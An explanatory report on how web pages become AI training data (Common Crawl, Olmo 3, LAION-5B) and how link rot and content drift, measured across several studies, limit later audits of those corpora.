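# Web decay and the auditing of AI training data

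## How web pages become training data, and what an auditor needs from them

AI developers train each model on a very large collection of text and images, called its training corpus, most of which comes from the web. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages supply 76% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the main corpus of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A developer may train on the same copy of a page for years. In that time, the page's owner may edit, move or delete it, block crawlers, or stop paying for the domain name. Anyone who later wants to check what the model learned from may find that the source is gone.

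Pages are lost through link rot, when a web address stops working, and content drift, when the address still works but returns different content. Both affect the web references in scholarly papers. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier study in which more than 75% of such references led to content that had changed since the citation.

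### From page to corpus

A small museum's website might have a page with a few paragraphs about a steam engine and one photograph. A crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, finds the page's address through a link on another site. The most important crawler for public research is CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes bulk copies of the web about once a month. Many training corpora are built from these copies. The November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages.

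CCBot may never crawl the museum's site. A site's owner can block it through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Even if the owner allows it, the Common Crawl dataset generally includes only a random selection of a site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describe the dataset as a sample of the web. Some developers also run their own crawlers. The Olmo 3 team, for example, crawled the web for academic papers and collected 238 million PDF documents. A private crawl like this leaves no public copy unless the developer publishes one.

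When the crawler requests the address, the museum's server answers with a three-digit status code. Google's guide for website owners sorts the codes by their first digit:

- 2xx: success. The usual code is 200, and the page comes with it.
- 3xx: the content is at another address, to which the server redirects the crawler.
- 4xx: the server will not or cannot fill the request. It sends 403 when it refuses access and 404 when it cannot find the page.
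- 5xx: something has gone wrong on the server itself.

Sometimes no code comes back at all, because the domain name leads nowhere or the connection times out.

Status codes are imperfect evidence of whether a page still exists. A 404 means that the page is missing, but not necessarily for good; according to MDN's *404 Not Found*, a server should send 410 for a permanent removal. A 429 means only that the crawler has sent too many requests. The most troublesome case for anyone counting dead pages is the soft 404, an error or placeholder page that the server wrongly reports as a success, because a program that checks only the status code will count the page as live. Common causes listed by Google include a broken connection to the site's database and a missing script file.

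If the fetch succeeds, Common Crawl stores a capture, which is one dated copy of the page. The main file format, WARC, preserves the server's raw response, along with how the crawler made the request and details of the crawl. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes two lighter formats made from the same material, WAT for metadata and links and WET for plain text. Some captures are incomplete because Common Crawl cut off long pages at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since. A developer who trained on an older capture of a long page therefore never had the end of it. In its August 2016 crawl, Common Crawl also began publishing failed requests, redirects and robots.txt files, separately from the main captures. An old robots.txt file can show what a site's owner permitted at the time, even if the owner has since changed the live version.

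Common Crawl usually collects the same page more than once. According to its *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler had already visited all but about 660 million of that month's 2.19 billion addresses.

Next, the developer extracts the text, and two teams using different methods can turn identical captures into different corpora. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two methods on Common Crawl's raw pages. Taking all the text on each page, including menus and footers, gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl. Trafilatura, a tool designed to pick out the main content, gave 45 billion. So even with the right capture of the museum page, an auditor needs to know which tool the developer used before saying what text the model was trained on.

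Filters and duplicate removal then discard most of what remains. *Olmo 3* gives the counts for its web text:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Starting pool: 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language (English only) | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
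| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about one in eighty of the original documents survives, so the fact that a page was in Common Crawl is poor evidence that a model trained on it.

Removing near-copies can also obscure provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and on what terms. Olmo 3's developers grouped nearly identical documents, including texts that appear on several sites with different headers or footers, and kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a hobby site had copied the museum's paragraphs and CCBot visited it last, the corpus would contain the museum's words under the hobby site's address, with the later date. This can happen without any web decay, and a complete copy of the finished corpus does not restore the museum's address or crawl date.

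### Datasets with and without their content

The photograph reaches training data by a different route. The best-known public example is LAION-5B, a collection of image addresses with captions from the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) searched Common Crawl's metadata for image links with alt-text, the short description that a web page supplies in case the picture cannot load. They downloaded the images from the live web and scored each one with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a text match. They discarded pairs below a set score, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. *LAION-5B* reports 5.85 billion remaining pairs; other works, such as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality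 Assessment*), give 5.86 billion.

LAION then published the list without the pictures. Each entry has an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the image's height and width, and a few automatic scores. It doesn't include a date or the address of the page where the picture appeared. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, describe the same gap in CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion pairs from the same source. The image's address often belongs to a content delivery company that stores files for thousands of sites. For the steam engine, an auditor might learn which company served the file but nothing about the museum.

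LAION-5B is a URL-list dataset, which means its publisher releases web addresses with labels or captions, but no content. A snapshot dataset includes the content, fixed at one date. Common Crawl's monthly releases are snapshots, and so is the text corpus that Olmo 3's developers published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) defines the difference formally. A URL-list dataset is a set of pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is the caption or label. The maintainer saw the content of *url*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ, but a user fetches the address at a later time *t*ᵢ′ and gets whatever it returns then. With a snapshot, the user gets the content from *t*ᵢ.

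Even a snapshot can differ slightly from what a model was trained on. Olmo 3's released corpora are reconstructions of the data that the training runs sampled. They include every document that contributed at least one token, so the model may have been trained on only part of a page in the release.

Carlini and colleagues say maintainers publish only addresses because of storage cost, privacy and copyright. LAION's own documents support this. The pictures behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and the datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B* rules out archiving them because of their size. It also notes that LAION does not own the copyright in the images or the text. LAION's *Questions, answered* calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and says LAION discarded the photos after scoring them.

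The privacy argument treats link rot as a safeguard. A person who finds a sensitive picture of themselves can ask the hosting site to delete it, and according to the datasheet, the picture then drops out of LAION-5B automatically. This protects the person only against later downloads. A developer who downloaded the picture in 2022 still has it, but an auditor who looks for it after the deletion cannot see it.

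The list can also change. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. An auditor who uses the current list to examine an early image model is working from different addresses than the model's developer had.

### What is left at the address

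When an audit begins, each source is in one of four states. In the table below, "web archive" means a collection of captures kept for later use, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

| State of the source | What a request returns | What an auditor without the developer's copy can get |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The original content | The original |
| Changed | Different content, with a success code | The original, if an archive captured it before the change |
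| Gone but archived | An error, no answer or a soft 404 | A capture, possibly from another date than the developer's |
| Gone and unarchived | An error, no answer or a soft 404 | Nothing, unless someone who downloaded it earlier shares a copy |

The first two states are hard to tell apart from outside because in both the server reports success and returns plausible content. To check whether the content is the same, the auditor needs an earlier copy or a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues found that very few datasets came with hashes, and no modern ones did. After the researchers warned the maintainers, hash checks were added to six of the ten datasets in the study.

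Text from Common Crawl is easier to audit than the table suggests. The developer worked from a stored capture, which is still public even if the museum has since closed its website. An auditor only needs to know which capture the developer used. LAION-5B's pictures came from the live web, so its users depend on every server that hosted them.

### Who is checking, and for what

How much any of this matters depends on what the auditor has in hand.

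An auditor with access to the developer's stored copy, such as a member of the developer's staff or an expert authorized by a court or regulator, can read the corpus even if the original pages have changed or disappeared. The auditor then loses only the ability to compare the copy with the original sites.

When an auditor reconstructs a corpus from a list of web addresses, each dead or altered page leaves a gap or a false entry. Most researchers who study LAION-5B work from such a list.

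An auditor with only the model and the developer's public statements has no list of web addresses that could stop working, but still loses test material when old pages disappear. Membership inference, for example, means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training corpus, and the auditor needs the item to try it.

Which of these positions an outsider is in depends on what the developer discloses. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that it had trained early versions on LAION's datasets. Taylor and colleagues point out that for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, in 2024, it disclosed only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Even a perfectly preserved web would not help an auditor much here, because the disclosure is too vague.

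Auditors take on four main tasks, and a source that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Rebuilding a corpus, for instance to train a comparable model and study it, requires the exact content of every page. It also requires the processing steps, as the two Portuguese extractions show. A few missing pages may do little harm if they are a random sample of the corpus.

To trace where a training example came from, an auditor needs its source and date. An old capture of the museum's page can show who published the paragraphs and when, even if a banner or menu has changed since. An image address recorded without its page or a date may not be enough to show either.

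Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, is easier to prove than to rule out. An auditor can prove it with a single page that contains the questions, provided the page comes from a confirmed copy of the corpus. Ruling it out requires the exact content of the whole corpus, because any page that has vanished might have contained the questions.

Holding a developer to account requires a record that can serve as proof. If the museum complains that a company trained on its photograph against its wishes, the current site is weak evidence of what it contained, or what its robots.txt file allowed, on the day of the crawl. A dated capture from a third party is stronger evidence. The developer's own copy may be the most complete record, but because the developer is under investigation, a court or regulator will want some assurance that nobody has altered it.

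## How fast web addresses stop working

Researchers measure link rot by requesting each address on a list of old web addresses and counting how many still work. In two large counts from 2023, 25% and about 65% of the addresses were dead. The counts used different sets of addresses, and neither set is a fair sample of the whole web.

### The main counts

For the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled the addresses of 999,989 pages that Common Crawl had collected, about 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023. The team requested them between October 12 and November 6, 2023, and 25% no longer worked. For 16% of the sample, the page was gone but the site still worked, and for 9%, the whole site was gone.

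The researchers counted a page as dead only if its domain no longer existed or it returned one of nine status codes (204, 400, 404, 410, 500, 501, 502, 503 and 523). They counted everything else as alive, including soft 404s, refusals with a 403 and most timeouts. After a first pass that allowed each server one second, they retried failing addresses with headers that imitated an ordinary browser, because many sites block automated requests. Then they retried the addresses that had returned a 429 or no code, with a longer time limit, and finally looked up the missing domains again. The 25% figure is therefore cautious, although a 503 may only mean that a server was down that day.

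Older pages were generally more often dead, but the share didn't rise steadily with age. It was 8% for pages from 2023, 15% for 2022, 22% for 2021, 27% for 2020 and 32% for 2019. It then fell to 31% for 2018 and 26% for 2017, before rising to 30% for 2016, 31% for 2015, 35% for 2014 and 38% for 2013. Age can't explain why pages from 2017 were less often dead than pages from 2019. Common Crawl probably visited a different mix of sites in those years.

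Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), from Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive, started from the Wayback Machine instead. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* covers 27.3 million addresses that the archive first captured between 1996 and 2021. In 2023, only 35.3% led to a page with a success code, even after the crawler followed redirects. Another 25.1% returned a 4xx code. The remaining 39.6% failed because the domain no longer existed, the connection timed out, there was a server-side error, or a redirect was unusable. The team counted all of these as dead.

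Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021), in *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, tested outside links in New York Times articles. The newspaper supplied 2.28 million links from 553,693 articles published between 1996 and mid-2019. The researchers tested only the 72% that led to a specific page rather than a home page, and a quarter of these were dead. The dead share was 6% for articles published in 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998. They counted 403 ("forbidden") responses as dead, so the total includes any links that failed only because a site blocked their script.

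The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) partly repeats an earlier study. Its researchers did not have the original list, so they extracted about 88,000 outside links from archived copies of the newspaper's 2013 pages. Of these links, 40% were dead, close to the 38% Pew found for pages from that year.

The highest figure in circulation comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search-engine marketing. Stox (2024), in *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years*, reports that 66.5% of the links to about 2.1 million websites had "rotted" since 2013. But Ahrefs counts a link as lost if the page that carries it has disappeared, moved or dropped out of the company's index, or if that page's owner has removed the link. Removal by the owner accounts for 34.2% of the lost links. The page a lost link pointed to may still work, so the figure is a poor measure of how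 fast web addresses stop working.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Addresses | Counted as dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages in Common Crawl, 2013–2023 | Nine status codes, missing domains | 25% |
| Garg and colleagues | Wayback Machine addresses first captured 1996–2021 | Anything that did not end in a success code | 65% |
| Zittrain and colleagues | Links to specific pages in New York Times articles, 1996–2019 | Error codes including 403, failed connections | 25% |
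| Internet Archive | Outside links in New York Times pages from 2013 | Error codes, failed connections, missing domains | 40% |
| Stox | Links to 2.1 million sites since 2013 | Link no longer found on the page that carried it | 66.5% |

The Old Dominion sample goes back to 1996, but the age of its addresses explains only part of the gap between its results and Pew's. About 60% of its addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 were dead, compared with a Pew average of 30% for 2013 to 2021.

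Definitions account for some of the gap between Garg and colleagues' figure and Pew's. Garg's poster puts failed connections at 9% of all addresses, and Pew would have counted many of these as alive. Redirects add about five percentage points. *Not Here, Go There* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the 11 million addresses in the sample that redirected the crawler ended in an error. These errors include about 1.45 million addresses (13% of the 11 million) where the crawler could not work out where to go, either because the server gave a malformed destination or because the redirect instruction was inside the page, where a browser would have followed it. Some of these may open normally for a human reader. Counting all the failed connections and unresolved redirects as alive would still leave about half of the sample dead.

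Redirects can also make a lost page look alive. Garg and colleagues found that about 2.5 million addresses led to a working page at a substantially different address. For example, some addresses on local newspapers' sites now forward to the home page of USA Today, so the request ends in a success code even though the original article may be gone. Counting all these addresses as dead lowers the share alive from 35% to about 26%, but that is too strict because some of the pages have only moved. Neither figure measures how often a working address returns something other than the original page.

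The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the sampling frame, the list each team drew from. Common Crawl's release for a given spring contains pages that were online that spring, some new and some many years old. A page that stayed up for a decade had far more chances to appear in one of Pew's eleven yearly samples than a page that lasted a month, so the Pew sample leans towards durable pages. It also tracks their survival only from the crawl, when they had already been online for some time.

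The Wayback Machine's index, by contrast, has an entry for every address the archive ever captured, including pages it captured only once. But the Old Dominion sample isn't a simple random sample of that index either. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that they began with every 6,000th line. Each line stands for one capture, so an address with more than 6,000 captures was certain to be included, while an address with one capture had a one in 6,000 chance. To keep famous sites from dominating the sample, the team kept a number of addresses per domain that grew only with the logarithm of the domain's size, which cut google.com from 1.8 million addresses to 459. For most years from 2004 to 2020, they also discarded 90% of the domains that had only one address. They added home pages for the early years, which had too few addresses.

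The sample favoured often-captured addresses, added home pages and dropped one-page domains, all of which probably raised the share of addresses still alive. A plain sample of one in every thousand archived addresses might well have been more than 65% dead. The team does not claim that its sample represents the web, and says that a perfectly representative one is infeasible.

The lowest rates of dead links are for links on pages that are still online. Chapekis and colleagues collected news and government pages from spring 2023 and tested a sample of their links that autumn. They found that 5% of the outside links on news pages were dead, as were 6% of the links on government pages and 11% of the references on English Wikipedia. These pages had themselves survived until 2023, and many have editors who repair links. Press coverage tends to quote a larger number from the same data, the share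 of pages with at least one dead link, which was 23% for news and 54% for Wikipedia.

### The rate of loss is not constant

A half-life, the time in which half of a group disappears, would make these studies easier to compare. If addresses die at a constant rate λ, the share still alive after *t* years is *s* = e^(−λ*t*), and so

half-life = *t* × ln 2 / −ln *s*

In the Pew sample, 62% of the 2013 addresses still worked after about ten years, which gives a half-life of 10 × 0.693 / 0.478, or about 14.5 years. The same formula gives 7 years for the 2021 group, with 78% still working after about two and a half years, and about 4 years for the 2023 group, with 92% still working after half a year. The three half-lives would be the same if addresses stopped working at a constant rate.

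Errors in checking may be part of the reason. If a few servers were down on the day of the test, the pages wrongly counted as dead would matter most for the youngest groups, where few pages have really died. But even if three percentage points of the losses in each year's group were such errors, the half-lives for 2021 and 2013 would still be about 8 and 16 years.

A mixture of short-lived and long-lived addresses fits better. Suppose that 60% of addresses never stop working and the other 40% have a half-life of two and a half years. Then 80% still work after two and a half years and 62.5% after ten, close to Pew's 78% and 62%. No address is permanent, and other mixtures would fit about as well, but the example shows that the half-life lengthens with age because the fragile addresses fail early and leave mostly durable ones.

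Wallace Koehler's early work found the same pattern. According to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009), he followed a random collection of web addresses. About 67% stopped working over four years, and then the losses leveled off. He estimated the half-life of a web page at about two years, but that figure describes only the early period of rapid loss.

More recently, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) compared Common Crawl's releases from 2020 to 2025 to study which domains recur. In its simplest model, each crawl captures a share *c* of the available domains, and a share α of those domains survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's domains that appears again *n* crawls later should then be *c*α^*n*. *c* and α should also predict how fast the running total of distinct domains grows.

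The overlaps between crawls suggested high survival, but the running total suggested lower survival. The researchers then added a permanent core, a share κ of all domains that every crawl captures. The expected overlap becomes κ + (1 − κ)*c*α^*n*, where *c* and α now describe only the domains outside the core. With this change, both kinds of data gave a core of about 40%. This is not a direct estimate of how many domains are still alive, because Common Crawl's choices about which domains to revisit help create the core.

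Individual addresses have a much smaller core than domains. In a separate archive of German university websites, the same researchers found a core of only 6% of addresses. A constant rate of turnover works quite well because the core is so small. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) fitted one to 15 crawls of those sites between 2013 and 2021. They estimated that 27% of addresses turn over each year, a half-life of 2.2 years. Again, the test is whether an address reappears in a crawl, so a page that is still online but has lost the links leading to it would count as gone.

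The New York Times links also seem to die at closer to a constant rate, but a much slower one. Counting to mid-2019, when the dataset ends, the shares of links from 2018, 2008 and 1998 that are dead give half-lives of about 11, 14 and 11 years. The 2018 estimate would change a lot if the links had been checked a few months earlier or later. Journalists may link to fewer of the pages that vanish within months.

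### The two-year half-life

The Old Dominion team reported a half-life of two years for all web pages, nine years for top-level pages (a site's home page) and one year for deep links (addresses of pages further inside a site). The team used a standard method but applied it only to addresses that were already dead.

The method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Nobody knows how long those patients will live, but they have lived at least this long, and the estimator uses that information. At each time *tᵢ* when a death occurs, it takes the number of deaths, *dᵢ*, and the number of subjects still alive and under observation just before, *nᵢ*. The estimated chance of surviving beyond time *t* is the product, over all those times up to *t*, of

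1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*

Suppose a study tracks ten addresses. Two stop working after one year, so the estimated share still working drops to 80%. Four more were added recently and were still working when last checked, after two years. They now leave the calculation, and four addresses remain. One of these stops working after three years, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4 and brings it to 60%. The last three still work when the study ends. The estimate never falls to 50%, so the half-life is longer than the study can measure.

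If we keep only the three dead addresses, which lasted one, one and three years, the median lifetime is one year and the survival curve falls to zero at year three. With no working addresses in the data, the estimator describes only how long the dead ones lasted.

Garg and colleagues' analysis covered 7.4 million addresses that were dead in 2023. They measured each address's lifespan from its first successful capture to the first failed capture after its last success. They left out 6.4 million addresses with only one capture, 2.3 million that had never returned a success code to the archive, and every address that was still alive. Leaving out the single-capture addresses may raise the estimated lifespan, because many of those pages may have been very short-lived, while leaving out the living pages lowers it, because they include the longest-lived of all. The two-year figure therefore means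 that about half of the addresses known to have died did so within two years of their first capture. The team reports a similar median lifespan of 2.3 years for the same addresses.

The team's own status checks rule out a two-year half-life for the whole sample. If the half-life were a constant two years and each year had the same number of addresses, about 17% of the addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 would still have been working in 2023. The actual share was about 40%. Only 2020 and 2021 had more than half of their addresses still working, which suggests a half-life of roughly three to four years for recent addresses in this sample.

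Leaving out pages that are still online also makes newer pages look shorter-lived than they are. On the poster, Garg and colleagues give half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, six to seven years for the early 2000s, and six months to three years for 2003 to 2021. But an address first captured in 2020 that had stopped working by June 2023 can have lasted at most three and a half years, while one from 1997 could have lasted 26. These half-lives are therefore not evidence that newer pages disappear sooner, although they may.

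### Which pages vanish soonest

The same problem affects the comparison of home pages with deep links. Among addresses that had stopped working, the median lifespan was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deep links. However, the team had added home pages to fill out the early years, so the home pages in the sample had more time to age. For addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021, the medians were 2.6 years for home pages and one year for deep links, and about 40% of each kind still worked in 2023. Deep links do seem to stop working sooner, but the difference is smaller than the full-sample medians imply.

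How quickly addresses stop working also depends on the kind of site. In an 18-year archive of popular German websites, *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017) found that 73% of the addresses on shopping sites stopped working within their first year. Shops remove a product's page when they stop selling the product.

Official sites are less stable than they look. Zittrain and colleagues found that deep links to .gov and .edu addresses stop working faster than average. The White House keeps the same domain, but each new administration rearranges the pages on it. When a private firm closes, its whole domain may stop working, whereas a government department keeps its domain and replaces the pages. Chapekis and colleagues found the most broken links on the pages of city governments.

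Comparisons like these are fair only between pages of similar age. In the New York Times data, 36% of the links in the Sports section were dead, against 13% in The Upshot, a section known for data journalism. But the Sports links averaged 3,196 days old, and The Upshot's averaged 1,450. After adjusting for age, Zittrain and colleagues still found differences between sections. Of the 15 sections with the most articles, Health had the lowest rate of dead links, about 17% below the newspaper's overall rate, and Travel had the highest.

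Posts on social media disappear fastest, and Pew's data on them is unusually good because the researchers tracked the losses as they happened. Chapekis and colleagues collected 4.8 million public tweets between March 8 and April 27, 2023, and checked them every day until June 15. By then, 18% were no longer visible. In 60% of these cases the whole account had gone private, been suspended or been deleted, and in the rest the user had deleted only that tweet. Losses came early, with 3% of tweets gone within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. Some tweets (6%) vanished and later came back.

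The losses varied widely by language and type of account. About 49% of Turkish tweets and 42% of Arabic ones disappeared, compared with 20% of English, 10% of Japanese and 7% of Thai tweets. Accounts that still used the default profile picture lost 58% of their tweets, compared with 17% for accounts with their own picture. Unverified accounts lost 21% and verified ones 9%. The missing tweets also tended to come from newer accounts with few followers.

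Uneven loss changes a sample's makeup as well as its size. Someone who had collected 500 Turkish and 500 Japanese tweets that spring and fetched them again in mid-June would have got back about 255 Turkish and 450 Japanese tweets. The Turkish share would have fallen from 50% to 36% in under four months. Collecting more tweets at the start would not have prevented this, because the Turkish ones would still have disappeared at a higher rate.

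## How often a working address returns something else

A status check cannot show whether a page has kept its content. In the Old Dominion sample, more than half of the addresses had returned a success code every time the Wayback Machine visited. Garg and colleagues note that a success code shows only that the server sent something, and they had not yet measured drift when they published these results in 2024. To measure it, researchers need an old copy to compare with the new one and a rule for how much difference counts. The choice of rule greatly affects the result, with published figures for the share of working links that have drifted ranging from 6% to 76%.

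### Ways to compare two copies

The strictest comparison uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Identical files give the same code, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. A hash catches every change but cannot show how big the change is. If the museum's web host shrinks the photograph of the steam engine to make the page load faster, visitors see the same engine, but the photograph fails the check. *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016) gives this as the reason for not using ordinary hashes to match pictures.

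Websites routinely alter pictures. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) uploaded photographs to five social networks, downloaded them again and compared the hashes. Every copy from Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn differed from the original, while every copy from Flickr and Google+ matched. Facebook and LinkedIn also served different files when the same photograph appeared on two profiles.

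A perceptual hash is less sensitive to small changes because it describes a small greyscale version of the picture. *WasteBench* (2026) used one to find repeated images in collections of waste photographs, and reports that resized or re-encoded copies usually get the same hash. But two different pictures can also share a hash.

For text, a common measure is Jaccard similarity. It breaks each version into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either:

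*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose the museum's page once read "the engine pumped water from the mine until 1901". That sentence has seven runs of three words, from "the engine pumped" to "mine until 1901". If a curator corrects the year to 1911, only the last run changes. The two versions then share six of their eight distinct runs, so *J* = 0.75. If the curator instead changes "pumped" to "drained", three runs change and the versions share four of ten, so *J* = 0.4. Changing the verb lowers the score more, even though it hardly alters the meaning and changing the year alters a fact.

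Small edits barely change the similarity score of a long page. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page leaves 491 of 501 five-word runs in common, a score of 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold that *RefinedGAW* (2026) uses for German academic pages. The researcher also has to separate the text from the menus, scripts and comments around it. According to *evaluating document similarity detection approaches* (2024), a page can change its layout and keep the same content, which is obvious to a person but not to a program.

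The third approach compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model such as CLIP computes from a picture or a text, and similar items get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Shrinking a photograph moves its embedding only a little, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off below which the image counts as changed. Heavier compression alone can count as a change if the cut-off is very high, but a photograph of a different steam engine might pass as the original if it is low.

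### The LAION-400M comparison

The largest comparison for training data had to rely on embeddings because nobody had saved the original files. LAION had published the addresses, captions and CLIP embeddings of about 400 million images as LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B (*LAION-400M*, 2021).

Carlini and colleagues compared the embeddings from the release, which they date to November 2021, with those of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By that test, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, or 43% and 45% of the roughly 408 million on the list. About three quarters of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image.

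The cut-off of 0.99 also catches pictures that a host had only resized or compressed. The researchers did not have the original files, so they could not separate these from replacements. A different picture would almost always score below 0.99, so 183 million, nearly half of the pictures, is best read as an upper limit on the number of replacements they could have found, and the real number may be far smaller.

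The timing also suggests that many of the differences were harmless. The count reached 175 million within about five months of the release, then rose by only 8 million in the next four. If owners had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, it would have risen much more. Some pages may change soon after a crawler finds them and then change little afterward, just as many links stop working early. Or the researchers' software may have processed the images differently from LAION's, which would have shifted many embeddings at once.

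### Drift in cited links

Studies of cited links show more clearly what has changed, because the researchers had either old text to compare or a person to judge. Zittrain and colleagues tested links in New York Times articles, then had people review a random 4,500 of those that still worked. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, the team's summary in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that 13% no longer led to the information the article had referred to. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009. One article from 2008 linked to the page of a New York City Council member, and the same address now leads to the site of whoever holds the seat. A quarter of all the links to specific pages were dead, and 13% of the remaining three quarters is roughly another 10%, so about 35% no longer showed readers what the journalist had cited.

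*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found far more drift in the web pages that scientific papers cite, and is the source of the figure of more than 75% mentioned at the start. The team began with about 1.06 million web references from papers published between 1997 and 2012. For each one, they searched 19 web archives for the last capture before the paper's publication and the first one after it. If the two captures had identical text by four different measures, the team assumed that the paper's author had seen that text too. About 314,000 references passed this test. In August 2015 the team fetched the live pages and could compare 241,091 of them with the old captures. The text had changed on 76% of those pages.

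The team's four measures include a version of Jaccard similarity that compares single characters instead of runs of words. It gives "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" a perfect score because they use the same letters. Simhash, another of the four, is sensitive to word order and gives the pair 67 out of 100. Requiring a perfect score on all four measures avoids mistakes like this, but can also count a new line in a menu as drift.

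Under a looser rule, which counts a page as similar enough if its average score is above 80 out of 100, 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still similar in 2015, depending on the collection of papers. Under the strict rule, only about 25% were unchanged, and for papers from 2003 to 2005 the figure was about 10% or lower.

The selection of pages biases the result in the opposite direction. The team excluded about 32% of the references because the captures from before and after publication didn't match and it couldn't tell which version the author had seen. This would have removed most pages that change every week, so the 76% comes from pages that had been stable for at least a while.

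The New York Times and the scientific papers also cite different kinds of pages. About a third of the scientific references led to a site's home page, which its owner expects to update, whereas Zittrain and colleagues tested only links to specific pages. Drift in references from doctoral theses falls between the two, at about 50%, according to a 2017 study by Massicotte and Botter cited in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*.

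A program can easily mistake a failed download for drift. In the newest study, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 4,795 web pages cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI-written answers whose claims experts had checked. An AI model compared each claim with the passage that had supported it in 2023 and with the page as fetched in October 2026. Among working addresses, 21.9% of the passages seemed to have drifted, meaning the page no longer supported the claim. But many of the responses did not contain the page's main content, and after Zhang excluded these, the share fell to 5.8%.

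Of the 274 apparent cases of drift, 217 came from such responses. These were 96 error pages, parked pages and other substitutes, 73 refusals and bot checks, and 48 incomplete pages, often because their text loads only when a browser runs a script. Zhang used the same AI model to sort the responses, and a review of a sample suggested that the model flagged too many pages as unusable, so the 5.8% figure may leave out some real changes.

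The lower figure is closer to how often a page's owner had changed or removed the cited text within about three years, while the higher one is closer to the rate an auditor would find by saving every response that reports success. Some of the difference depends on whether a crawler or a person requests the page, because a site that sends a crawler a bot check may still show a person the original page.

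### Why the content changes

Most obviously, owners edit their pages, sometimes without saying so. Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Coming Back Differently*, studied 8,824 pages on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that went offline and came back in early 2025, while the agency was editing its site to comply with new executive orders. Most came back unchanged, but up to 1,569 had silent edits, and 957 of these still gave the old "last updated" date in their code. One page lost a section between January 24 and February 10 but kept its January 8 date. Some of the 957 may have changed only in a sidebar, because the team's software did not remove every menu.

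These edits were small, with a median of 14 words deleted and four added. Deleting 14 consecutive words from the middle of a 1,000-word page would leave a Jaccard score of about 0.98 for five-word runs. An auditor using a cut-off of 0.8 would accept the page as unchanged, even if the deleted words were important.

A redirect can replace one page with another without an error. Garg and colleagues found many addresses that now forward to a login page, a search engine or a page offering the domain for sale. The address of an old job listing on a Colorado School of Mines site leads to the school's home page. In the same sample, 333 addresses redirected to Twitter's login page, and 489, all on adult sites, redirected to the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up".

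Soft 404s produce similar errors. Zhang requested made-up addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered reported success. Some sent their home page, which looks like ordinary content. Image datasets have the same problem. *Theia* (2026), which describes a fresh download of a collection of disaster photographs, warns that a downloader can save error pages as images without reporting a problem.

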